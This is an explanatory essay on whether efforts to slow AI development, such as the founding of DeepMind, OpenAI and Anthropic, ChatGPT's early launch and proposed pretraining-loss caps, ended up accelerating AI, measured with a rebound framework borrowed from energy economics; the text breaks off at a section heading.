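# When interventions meant to slow AI development end up accelerating it

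## What it means for an attempt to slow AI to backfire

An action meant to slow artificial intelligence (AI) or make it safer backfires when it causes some capability to arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safe or controllable they are. Suppose a government bans AI companies in its territory from training more powerful systems for a year, and a company abroad sees a chance to overtake them and triples its budget. If the foreign company then builds a system that can do a research chemist's work, and does so sooner than anyone would have without the ban, the ban has backfired.

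People who want to slow AI mostly want time for research on how to control the systems and for laws and institutions to catch up. By late 2026, some of the companies building the most capable systems were also discussing a slowdown. In November, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with the company's own data and a list of drawbacks. People have claimed that many earlier efforts of this kind sped AI up. These efforts include companies founded for the sake of safety, a strand of safety research, an open letter, the dismissal of a chief executive, export controls on chips, and draft laws.

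The definition depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action, and nobody can observe that. Comparing progress before and after the action is a poor substitute, because AI may have been speeding up anyway. Progress can be faster after a ban than before it and still be slower than it would have been without the ban. Energy analysts have had the same problem assessing the claim that efficient machines make people use more energy. One analyst, in an account by the energy research organisation RMI, said that what matters is how much higher energy use would have been otherwise.

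### Delay, acceleration and rebound

Let D be the delay an action causes directly, before anyone reacts to it, and let A be the total acceleration from people's reactions. Both are measured in months and refer to the same named capability. The net delay is D − A. Rebound is A ÷ D, the share of the direct delay that those reactions cancel. An action backfires when A is larger than D, so rebound exceeds 100%.

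Suppose a capability would arrive in January 2030 if nobody interfered. A regulation holds developers back by 12 months, which would move the arrival to January 2031. Rivals react by spending more, which brings it forward by 4 months, to September 2030. Rebound is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. A newspaper could truthfully report that the regulation had set off a race, even though the capability still arrives 8 months later than it would have without the regulation. If the same regulation instead provoked 15 months of acceleration, the capability would arrive in October 2029, three months earlier than with no regulation. Rebound would then be 125%, and the regulation would have backfired.

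An appeal, by contrast, may cause no delay at all. If an open letter asks developers to stop and none of them does, D is zero and the ratio A ÷ D is undefined, but the net delay can still be calculated. If the letter convinces a few investors that the technology is worth their money, and their money brings the capability forward by a month, the net delay is minus one month. When an intervention causes no delay, any speed-up it provokes means it has backfired. In this respect, weak gestures are at greater risk of backfiring than strong measures, though the reaction to a weak gesture may also be tiny.

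The answer can also depend on which capability one picks. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) work through a simple version of Pachocki's limits. They argue that companies under a limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit then lapsed, a company could catch up very quickly and return to something close to the original trend. A capability due during the limit would then be delayed, but one due after the catch-up would arrive at almost the same time as without the limit, so rebound would be close to 100%. They judge that stored-up progress makes a slowdown bad on balance only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. This test is close to comparing A with D, except that it gives credit for the extra time even where the two paths meet again.

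The terms "rebound" and "backfire" come from energy economics. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines rebound as R = 1 − actual ÷ potential, where "potential" is the energy an efficiency improvement would save if nobody changed their habits and "actual" is the energy it does save. If the potential saving is D and changed habits add back A, then R = A ÷ D. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of replacing an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year with a model that should save 10. If the owner runs the new one more because it is cheaper to run, and so uses 1 extra kilowatt-hour, rebound is 10%. Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire, or Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better efficiency would raise total energy use.

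Economists still disagree about how often backfire happens. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for it. Five years later, Stern pointed to newer economy-wide studies that put rebound at around 100%, but called for more research before anyone relied on them. Estimates of the direct response, such as the owner running the air conditioner longer, tend to be modest. Estimates differ widely once economists add effects through prices, wages and growth. Disagreement about AI would probably follow the same pattern, because a regulated company's own response is easier to trace than the response of foreign governments or investors.

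Rebound can also be negative. Stern calls this "super-conservation", meaning that energy use falls by more than the improvement alone would account for. In AI, the equivalent would be one company's pause persuading a second company to pause. A would then be negative, and anyone looking only for reactions that speed up development would miss the effect.

The analogy with energy efficiency works well for the arithmetic but less well for the mechanism. Efficiency makes energy services cheaper, so people buy more of them, but a ban on training does not make AI cheaper. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a costless improvement from one that a policy forces on manufacturers, which may raise the product's price. Stern cites a model in which tightening a costly efficiency standard saves more energy than the standard requires. Research that makes a chatbot both safer and more useful looks more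 like the costless improvement, and a ban more like the costly standard. If the comparison holds, the research is more likely to backfire than the ban.

### Four things that can speed up

People who say an action "sped up AI" may mean that it sped up the frontier, one company or country, the release of products, or the supply of chips. These often speed up together, but one can speed up without the others.

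A company or country can speed up while staying far behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* comes with a list of models through December 2025, in which the best Chinese model scores about 145 and the best model from anywhere about 154. Chinese developers could have raised their best score by eight points that month without moving the frontier. Such a gain might matter a great deal to a government worried about China, but much less to someone worried about when the first dangerous system appears.

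Releases need to be considered separately, because a company can build a model without releasing it. The same list marks Google's GLaM, from December 2021, as unreleased. Its score of 109 is slightly above that of InstructGPT, which OpenAI offered to customers and which dates from the following month, though the uncertainty around both scores is larger than the difference between them. If Google had sold access to GLaM, the public would have had another capable model sooner, without any change in the best model a laboratory could build. The release might then have advanced the frontier by attracting investment and competitors, but that would need separate evidence. Conversely, a rule that requires months of testing before release delays products but leaves companies free to train the next model.

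A country that can no longer buy foreign chips may build its own chip factories faster, while its AI companies train weaker models, possibly for years, because they lack computing power. Whether the restriction has backfired then depends on whether one measures chipmaking or AI, and when.

Effort can also shift from one training method to another within a single company. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, and the pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Pachocki's limits would rest partly on the pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A cap on the loss would have let o3 through. Lorica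 also reports Anthropic's reply that such a cap would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still expect the cap to slow frontier development on balance, and they support it.

### Failure, other harms, and whether earlier is worse

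Many actions fail to slow AI without speeding it up. If nobody heeds or reacts to an open letter, D and A are both zero. A rebound of exactly 100% also has no net effect, because A fully offsets D.

Other actions do harm without speeding up AI. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), opponents of capping AI progress argue that a cap could delay advances in medicine, climate science and economic productivity, and that the delay could itself destabilise societies. They may be right, and some readers may find that reason enough to oppose a cap. But these harms come from a slowdown that works, so they don't count as backfire. A critic who raises both objections about the same capability is contradicting themselves, because a cap cannot both delay and accelerate it.

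The purpose of an action also matters. Export controls and pause letters aim to delay AI, so it is fair to judge them by the months they gain or lose. A company that sets out to build AI more carefully than its rivals, or a researcher who finds a way to make models follow instructions, usually doesn't intend any delay. D is then zero and any acceleration counts as backfire, even though the action may have done exactly what it was meant to do. Someone who thinks a technique greatly lowers the chance of a disaster might knowingly accept two months of acceleration in exchange. Judging such actions means weighing the acceleration against the safety gained.

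Some people doubt that speeding up AI development is harmful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task, but it presents the case for speed fairly. If such systems do what people intend, they could cure diseases and raise living standards, and it is better to have those benefits sooner. Research on making AI do what people intend may also depend on having advanced systems, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI could slow safety research too. A related worry is compute overhang, where computing power piles up unused during a pause and lets progress jump afterwards. The paper answers that racing means giving up some safety to gain an advantage, and that it raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well. Proof that an action backfired would not settle this dispute, since it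 would show only that AI development sped up.

### Measuring progress, and why the measures do not show causes

The discussion relies mainly on three kinds of measurement, one of which is the capability index. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years before December 2025 as in the two years before that, with the speedup starting in April 2024.

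Another is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them. It then fits a curve to each AI system's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the system would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts this "time horizon" at about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (This is how long the tasks take people. The AI usually finishes them much faster.) *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, although the models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgment.

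The last is pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

The estimated size of a speed-up depends on how capability is measured. For the acceleration of 2024, Epoch AI finds a 90% speed-up on its own index and 40% on METR's time horizons, where the break comes six months later. The gains may also be narrower than they appear, because the three measures that show acceleration in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Equal steps on a chart also need not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity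 of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing scale of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. This is a good reason to count delay and acceleration in months, since people can agree that a capability came in September instead of January without agreeing on how big a step it was.

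None of these measures identifies a cause. The break that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 came eighteen months after the United States restricted chip exports to China, thirteen months after a famous open letter called for a pause, and five months after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. Someone already convinced that one of these backfired will see the chart as confirmation, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Epoch AI links the timing to the rise of "reasoning" models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

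Access to a company's internal data can narrow down the causes of a speed-up without settling them. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, using interviews and internal data to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. They estimated that the company's scores on its version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when all developers' models were included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share, and much of the evidence that Anthropic had redacted from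 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was open to several interpretations. Three weeks later, Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) analyzed the same speed-up, allowing for the extra computing power that the company would have had reason to give its researchers, and put AI's share below 50%. If inside access leaves this much room for disagreement about one company in one year, a change of pace in a public chart cannot show that a letter or a law was responsible.

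## How warnings about AI helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI, which have both built frontier AI systems, got started partly through people who feared such systems. The founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, met their first major investor through Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 because they thought AI was dangerous and did not trust Google with it. This history is the basis for the claim that the people most worried about AI helped to speed it up. A lawsuit between two of OpenAI's founders has made many of their private emails public, so there is unusually good evidence of why they acted, but much less evidence of how far they changed the timing of AI development.

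### DeepMind's first investors

In 2010 few scientists or investors took seriously the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most mental tasks. Some who did met at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a small research charity. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke there that year. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel at a party in Thiel's townhouse, and Thiel invested $2.25 million in DeepMind. Blockworks, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, dates the deal to December 2010 and reports that Thiel's firm got nearly half the company.

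Yudkowsky's circle introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel but did not give them the idea for DeepMind. The two had gone to America to look for money, according to the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby. Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. Another *Book review* of Mallaby, on the forum LessWrong, reports that he liked the investment partly because it was contrarian. People who expected AGI, whether they hoped for it or dreaded it, went to the same conference because hardly anyone else would discuss the subject, and Hassabis and Legg met Thiel there.

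Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is a clearer case of a warning bringing in money. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), by Musk's biographer, describes Hassabis's visit to Musk's rocket factory in 2012. Musk explained that he wanted to reach Mars in case a war or an asteroid ended civilisation on Earth. Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk thought silently for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor the company.

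A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. The LessWrong *Book review* calls Musk's boasting about his investment a "possibly important" cause of Google's decision to buy the company. When Musk heard of the plan at the end of 2013, he was dismayed and tried to raise money to stop it. By then Facebook had offered more for DeepMind than Google had. Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to consider AI more important than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it promised computing power. Google paid between $400 million and $650 million, by Arc's account. Thiel's deal three years earlier had implied a valuation of about $5 million.

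### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Musk's objection to Google was personal as well as strategic. Isaacson writes that at Musk's 2013 birthday party, Musk argued that AI systems without safeguards might replace humanity. Page replied that this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and accused him of bias in favour of his own species. Musk later told a podcast host that after the purchase Google had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world", practically unlimited money and computing power, and a man in charge who did not care about safety (Fortune, 2023). This is Musk's side of a quarrel with a former friend, and the two-thirds figure is his guess, but his account does explain what he did next.

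Musk first tried to get others to restrain Google. Page agreed to a safety council that included Musk, but it met only once. In May 2015 Musk explained the danger to President Obama and proposed regulation. He came away thinking that Obama understood the problem but would not act on it.

Some accounts credit *Superintelligence* with a large part. In this 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), both read it and met Bostrom at least once in 2015, according to a LessWrong commenter discussing the *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*. The dates limit how much the book can explain about Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and quarrelled with Page before it appeared. It may have mattered more to Altman, though he has credited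 Yudkowsky instead. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the whole post, in which Altman adds that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a phrase that The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also quotes. Altman offered the claim about accelerating AGI as an opinion, and perhaps as a taunt, because Yudkowsky had been publicly attacking his work. His account of why he started OpenAI should be more reliable, since he was describing his own decision.

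On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes company emails from court records. Altman suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get pay like that of a start-up. He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field.

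Altman and Musk had also been planning a public letter calling for regulation. In a June exchange reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman proposed delaying the letter until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Musk agreed. The letter might have achieved nothing, given Musk's impression of Obama, but they chose to start the laboratory before calling for regulation, even though they wanted both.

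OpenAI's founders did plan one internal safeguard. In November 2015, according to emails that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. As he described it, the rule applied only to release, so researchers could still have built the technology without that consent.

OpenAI launched that December and announced $1 billion in funding commitments. Musk had urged his co-founders to announce that figure, according to OpenAI (2024). But the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

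Musk left the board in 2018 and sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI had argued that the three-year limit had run out because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested in 2023, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (Fortune, 2026), and the case did not address whether OpenAI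 had sped up AI. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

### From warning to competitor

Anyone who warns that AI could end humanity has to convince people that immensely powerful AI can be built, perhaps soon. An entrepreneur raising money has to convince investors of the same thing. People who give the warning add that the AI may be uncontrollable, but listeners can discount that part, or believe it and still want to be involved. Altman combined the warning with the pitch when he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, as quoted in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023).

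People who take the danger seriously will next ask whether anyone can stop AI from being built. If they decide, as Altman did, that nobody can, they can only try to influence who builds it. Almost everyone who reaches this conclusion will trust themselves more than the current leader, whose faults they know. So they start a laboratory and hire some of the few people who can do the work. Musk has said that hiring Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, ended his friendship with Page. The new rival gives the leader a reason to hurry, and the next person who worries about AI will distrust both laboratories.

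This reasoning works only if the new laboratory lowers the risk by more than competition raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google would certainly build AGI first if nobody competed, with a 20% chance of disaster, while a new laboratory would run only a 10% chance if it got there first. If the new laboratory has a 30% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. But competition may make both laboratories cut corners. If that adds more than 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the new laboratory has made disaster more likely. With a 5% chance of winning, it lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, so an increase of that size from cutting corners would cancel the benefit.

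OpenAI's founders did not always think their chances were good. Fortune (2024) reported that when Musk was trying to make OpenAI part of Tesla, he wrote that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, and that even then "the probability of being a counterweight to Google is small". If the chance of success is that small, the case for trying to build advanced AI first looks weak unless the new laboratory would be much safer than the existing one.

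OpenAI's founders had another argument, though, that did not require them to be first. Isaacson writes that Musk and Altman discussed over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and decided that many competing systems would keep each other in check. If that is right, a laboratory in second place still does some good. It also means that the founders wanted more organizations to build advanced AI, and they planned to achieve this by giving the software away.

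### Objections to the plan of openness

People criticized that plan within weeks of the launch. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that publishing AI software would not solve the safety problem and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He pointed Musk to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay published the previous month on the blog Slate Star Codex. The exchange is in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

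Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, summarised for his colleagues the essay's worry about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes very quickly from modest ability to far beyond human ability. If that can happen, and if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. Without disputing this, Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant that everyone should share the benefits, not necessarily the science. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

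Less than a month after the launch, OpenAI's leaders had privately agreed that openness was temporary, and they gave attracting talent as the reason to keep it in the meantime. Attracting talent speeds up a laboratory's work, whatever the effect on safety.

Hassabis objected to OpenAI partly because he had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single project, which could slow down near the end because nobody would be chasing it. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he was also angry that Musk and Reid Hoffman, another of OpenAI's early backers, had attended DeepMind's safety meeting as guests, listened to its plans, and then helped to start a competitor. Yudkowsky, who had no company to protect, took the news worse. Big Think reports him saying that he realised on the day OpenAI launched that humanity probably would not survive. If Altman is right about what led him to start OpenAI,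 Yudkowsky's own warnings helped lead to its founding.

### Would DeepMind have found money elsewhere?

DeepMind might well have struggled without Thiel. Hassabis had no product in mind, and a prominent AI researcher told him that his idea for solving intelligence was "just nonsense", according to Blockworks. *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), an investor's blog post, argues that turning the company down made sense at the time. The founders probably had no better offer, since they sold nearly half the company for a little over $2 million.

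By late 2012 Thiel was refusing to invest more in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Musk invested around the same time, after one conversation, and about a year later Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company. If Thiel had said no in 2010, the founders would have had to find another eccentric backer, get by for two or three years, or take jobs elsewhere. Two or three years is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of the delay to DeepMind. The delay to AI as a whole would have been shorter, because in 2012 a University of Toronto team that included Sutskever won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and large technology companies began competing for people with those skills.

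DeepMind also did not lead the development of language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Its early funding may have sped up that development mainly by giving Google a laboratory that frightened Musk and Altman into starting their own.

### Would language models have come as early without OpenAI?

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI used it for a series of models called GPT, each much larger than the last. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, could write passable prose and attempt tasks nobody had specifically trained it to do. People disagree about how much later something similar would have appeared if OpenAI had not existed.

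Those who think it would have come years later can point out that Google had the design, the chips and the researchers, and still did not get there first. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence. The LessWrong *Book review* says that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve with size, and fell behind as a result. Mallaby also describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who struck the reviewer as a little short-sighted about AI's potential. Google was also cautious about releasing models. It did not release GLaM, a language model from December 2021 that its researchers compared with GPT-3.

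GLaM came nineteen months after GPT-3, which gives a first guess at the size of OpenAI's lead. Google's researchers might have taken longer without OpenAI, because they could learn from GPT-3's published results. But companies often finish a model months before they announce it, so the real gap may have been smaller.

There are also good reasons to think that OpenAI made little difference. The transformer was public, and Google had used it in 2018 to build its own successful language model, BERT. Computing power was getting cheaper, so the same training run cost less each year. Money was not much of an obstacle at first. OpenAI trained its first two GPT models before it set up its for-profit company, and the nonprofit raised roughly $135 million in all, a fraction of what Google had paid for DeepMind. OpenAI also hired researchers who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Sutskever might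 have stayed at Google and argued for larger models there, with access to far more computing power.

Altman expected others to catch up. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, a trial exhibit that Willison (2026) reproduces, he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and doing it "before Stability or someone else does". (Stability AI was a much smaller company.) He wrote that the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Seven years earlier, he had proposed starting a new laboratory to compete with Google. OpenAI released no such model at the time. If it had, and the plan had worked, the release would have offset some of the competition that OpenAI's founding had encouraged.

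Other companies had the chips, money and published research to train much larger models, but this does not show that any of them would have done so before there was proof that it was worth the expense. OpenAI's willingness to go first seems to have been its main contribution. Nobody has measured how much sooner AI systems arrived as a result. Costs were falling, so a more sceptical company would eventually have tried it too. A gain of one or two years is therefore plausible for a model like GPT-3, but five is hard to believe. The gain may have been larger for public chatbots, since Google was slower to release models than to build them. For later and more capable systems, it could have grown if OpenAI's success brought in investment early, or shrunk as other companies caught up.

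If the warnings brought that capability forward by even one year and caused no offsetting delay, they backfired for that capability, and it is hard to find any delay they caused before 2020. The same warnings drew people into safety research and campaigns for limits on AI. If those limits ever constrain developers, they will delay systems that do not exist yet, and the warnings could then turn out to have sped up GPT-3 but delayed something more dangerous.

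OpenAI's founding may also have prevented the single project Hassabis wanted, which would matter more than speeding up AI by a year or two if that project had ever been likely. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced and argues that much of Mallaby's own evidence shows Altman and Musk starting one for reasons unrelated to China, the rival people usually cite. The reviewer may be right about their motives, but Facebook had tried to outbid Google for DeepMind almost two years before OpenAI existed. Google would therefore probably have faced a rich competitor anyway, though perhaps one less willing to bet on larger models.

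## Anthropic's founding and the early launch of ChatGPT

In late 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, a company that promised to put safety first. Many OpenAI employees took the move as a rebuke of Sam Altman's approach. OpenAI's founders had similarly distrusted Google five years earlier, and in both cases worry about safety produced another company able to build frontier models. By 2022 Anthropic had a chatbot, which it chose not to release. Reuters reported in June 2026, in a story that Inside Retail reprinted, that rumours of this chatbot led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT.

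### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

Several of Anthropic's founders had helped to start the rapid growth of language models. In 2019 they worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model will improve as its developers make it larger and train it on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives their reasons for continuing to build such models. Some serious dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need those systems to study them. Some safety methods work only on large models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will want evidence from those models before they believe it.

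Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But a company that was too cautious would only study systems far behind the frontier, so its research might be of little use.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it publicly. It later cited this decision as an example of its caution about demonstrating frontier capabilities. A demonstration can make rivals hurry even if it reveals no technical details, because it shows them what is possible.

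### November 2022

That autumn OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, a much stronger model than GPT-3. Some employees were building a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

In mid-November rumours of Anthropic's project reached Altman, who told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. Kevin Roose of The New York Times described the scene in a February 2023 column, which Picciano (2023) reproduces in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* An executive announced that "Chat with GPT-3.5" would be released free to the public in two weeks. ChatGPT launched thirteen days later, on 30 November, so the announcement came on about 17 November.

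The order confused some employees, who had spent the year working towards GPT-4. To meet the deadline, OpenAI updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3. Some staff doubted that anyone would care. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months before, and Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days.

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview". Many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to an account quoted in Willison (2023). Others bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. In December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted that it had reached two million. Altman thought it unwise to advertise such fast growth and asked him to delete the tweet.

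Accounts of the motive differ slightly. Roose's sources said some executives feared that rivals, whom he did not name, would release chatbots before GPT-4 was out. He also reported that OpenAI wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4. The journalist Karen Hao, in her book on OpenAI, agrees with Reuters that a rumour about Anthropic set off the rush, but writes that Anthropic had no imminent release planned. One Anthropic employee has called Hao an unreliable source on the company, though on this point her account fits Anthropic's own statement that it was keeping Claude for research. These reports depend heavily on anonymous insiders, who may be some of the same people. They agree about the haste and the fear of competitors, so the rumour probably mattered, but executives who wanted feedback had a reason to launch early even without it.

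If Hao is right, OpenAI was racing to launch ChatGPT before a Claude release that nobody had scheduled. ChatGPT's launch then helped bring about Claude's. In March 2023, Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had shrunk. Much of that change was presumably due to ChatGPT.

### What came sooner, and by how much

The best estimate is that the public got a popular chatbot between three and four months sooner, which is the time between the actual launch and March 2023. This estimate is rough because OpenAI had only considered launching in March. The gain would be larger if GPT-4 would have been delayed, and smaller if another rumour or the wish for feedback would have led to an early launch anyway.

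The same evidence does not support the claim that the rush advanced frontier AI by three or four months. ChatGPT ran on an older model, and GPT-4 was nearly ready before anyone gave the order to hurry. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 and did so in March. The rush therefore changed when the public could use a chatbot, but not when OpenAI developed GPT-4.

Even for the product, the answer depends on which of Anthropic's actions we judge. If Anthropic had never existed, there would have been no rumour about it, and ChatGPT might have come out three or four months later. On that comparison, founding Anthropic brought chatbots forward. But suppose Anthropic had existed and been willing to release Claude as soon as it was ready, say in mid-August 2022 (an invented date). Compared with that, holding Claude back would have delayed the first good public chatbot by seven months, to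 mid-March 2023, if nobody had reacted. OpenAI's reaction brought the date forward by three and a half months, to the end of November. The rebound would be 3.5 ÷ 7, or 50%, and holding Claude back would still have delayed that chatbot by three and a half months.

So by this measure, founding Anthropic may have backfired, while the company's restraint in 2022 did not. The effect of the founding is harder to judge because many of the founders might otherwise have stayed at OpenAI, where they could have improved its models faster or argued against releasing them.

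### The reaction at Google and among investors

ChatGPT could still have sped up the development of later frontier models by making companies willing to spend more on them. By early February 2023 it had more than 30 million users. Google had declared a "code red" and was pushing ahead with more than a dozen AI tools, Microsoft had reached a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, and the Chinese company Baidu was preparing to release its own chatbot in March. BuzzFeed's share price more than doubled when it announced that it would use OpenAI's technology. Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million, so it stood to gain from the excitement that its unreleased chatbot had helped set off.

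Rivals complained that the underlying technology was not especially new. A researcher quoted by Semafor called ChatGPT a "user experience breakthrough", because people who had never dealt with AI could talk to it. This helps explain why Google reacted so strongly to a product built on methods it already knew. Google now had evidence that millions of people wanted a chatbot, and it scrambled to release one called Bard, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*.

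Only part of this counts as acceleration, because without the rush OpenAI might well have launched an assistant with GPT-4 in March, and that would have alarmed Google too. On this assumption, the boom started three or four months early, and later frontier models arrived earlier by about that much at most. The actual speedup was probably smaller, because progress also depends on things that ChatGPT could not change quickly, such as how many advanced chips factories could make.

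The estimate would be too low if launching early also made the boom bigger, but a better model launched later would probably have impressed investors more. The launch also prompted calls to slow AI down, as Semafor noted a year later, and any resulting delay would offset some of the acceleration.

Later rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence that Anthropic affected the frontier itself, because it involved the best systems the companies could build and went on for years. Reuters reported that around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after he saw OpenAI succeed with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI put more resources into its own version, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Reuters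 that he expected each company's releases to prompt releases from the other. Nobody can estimate the effect in months, because there is no abandoned launch date to compare with.

### How Anthropic's position on the frontier changed

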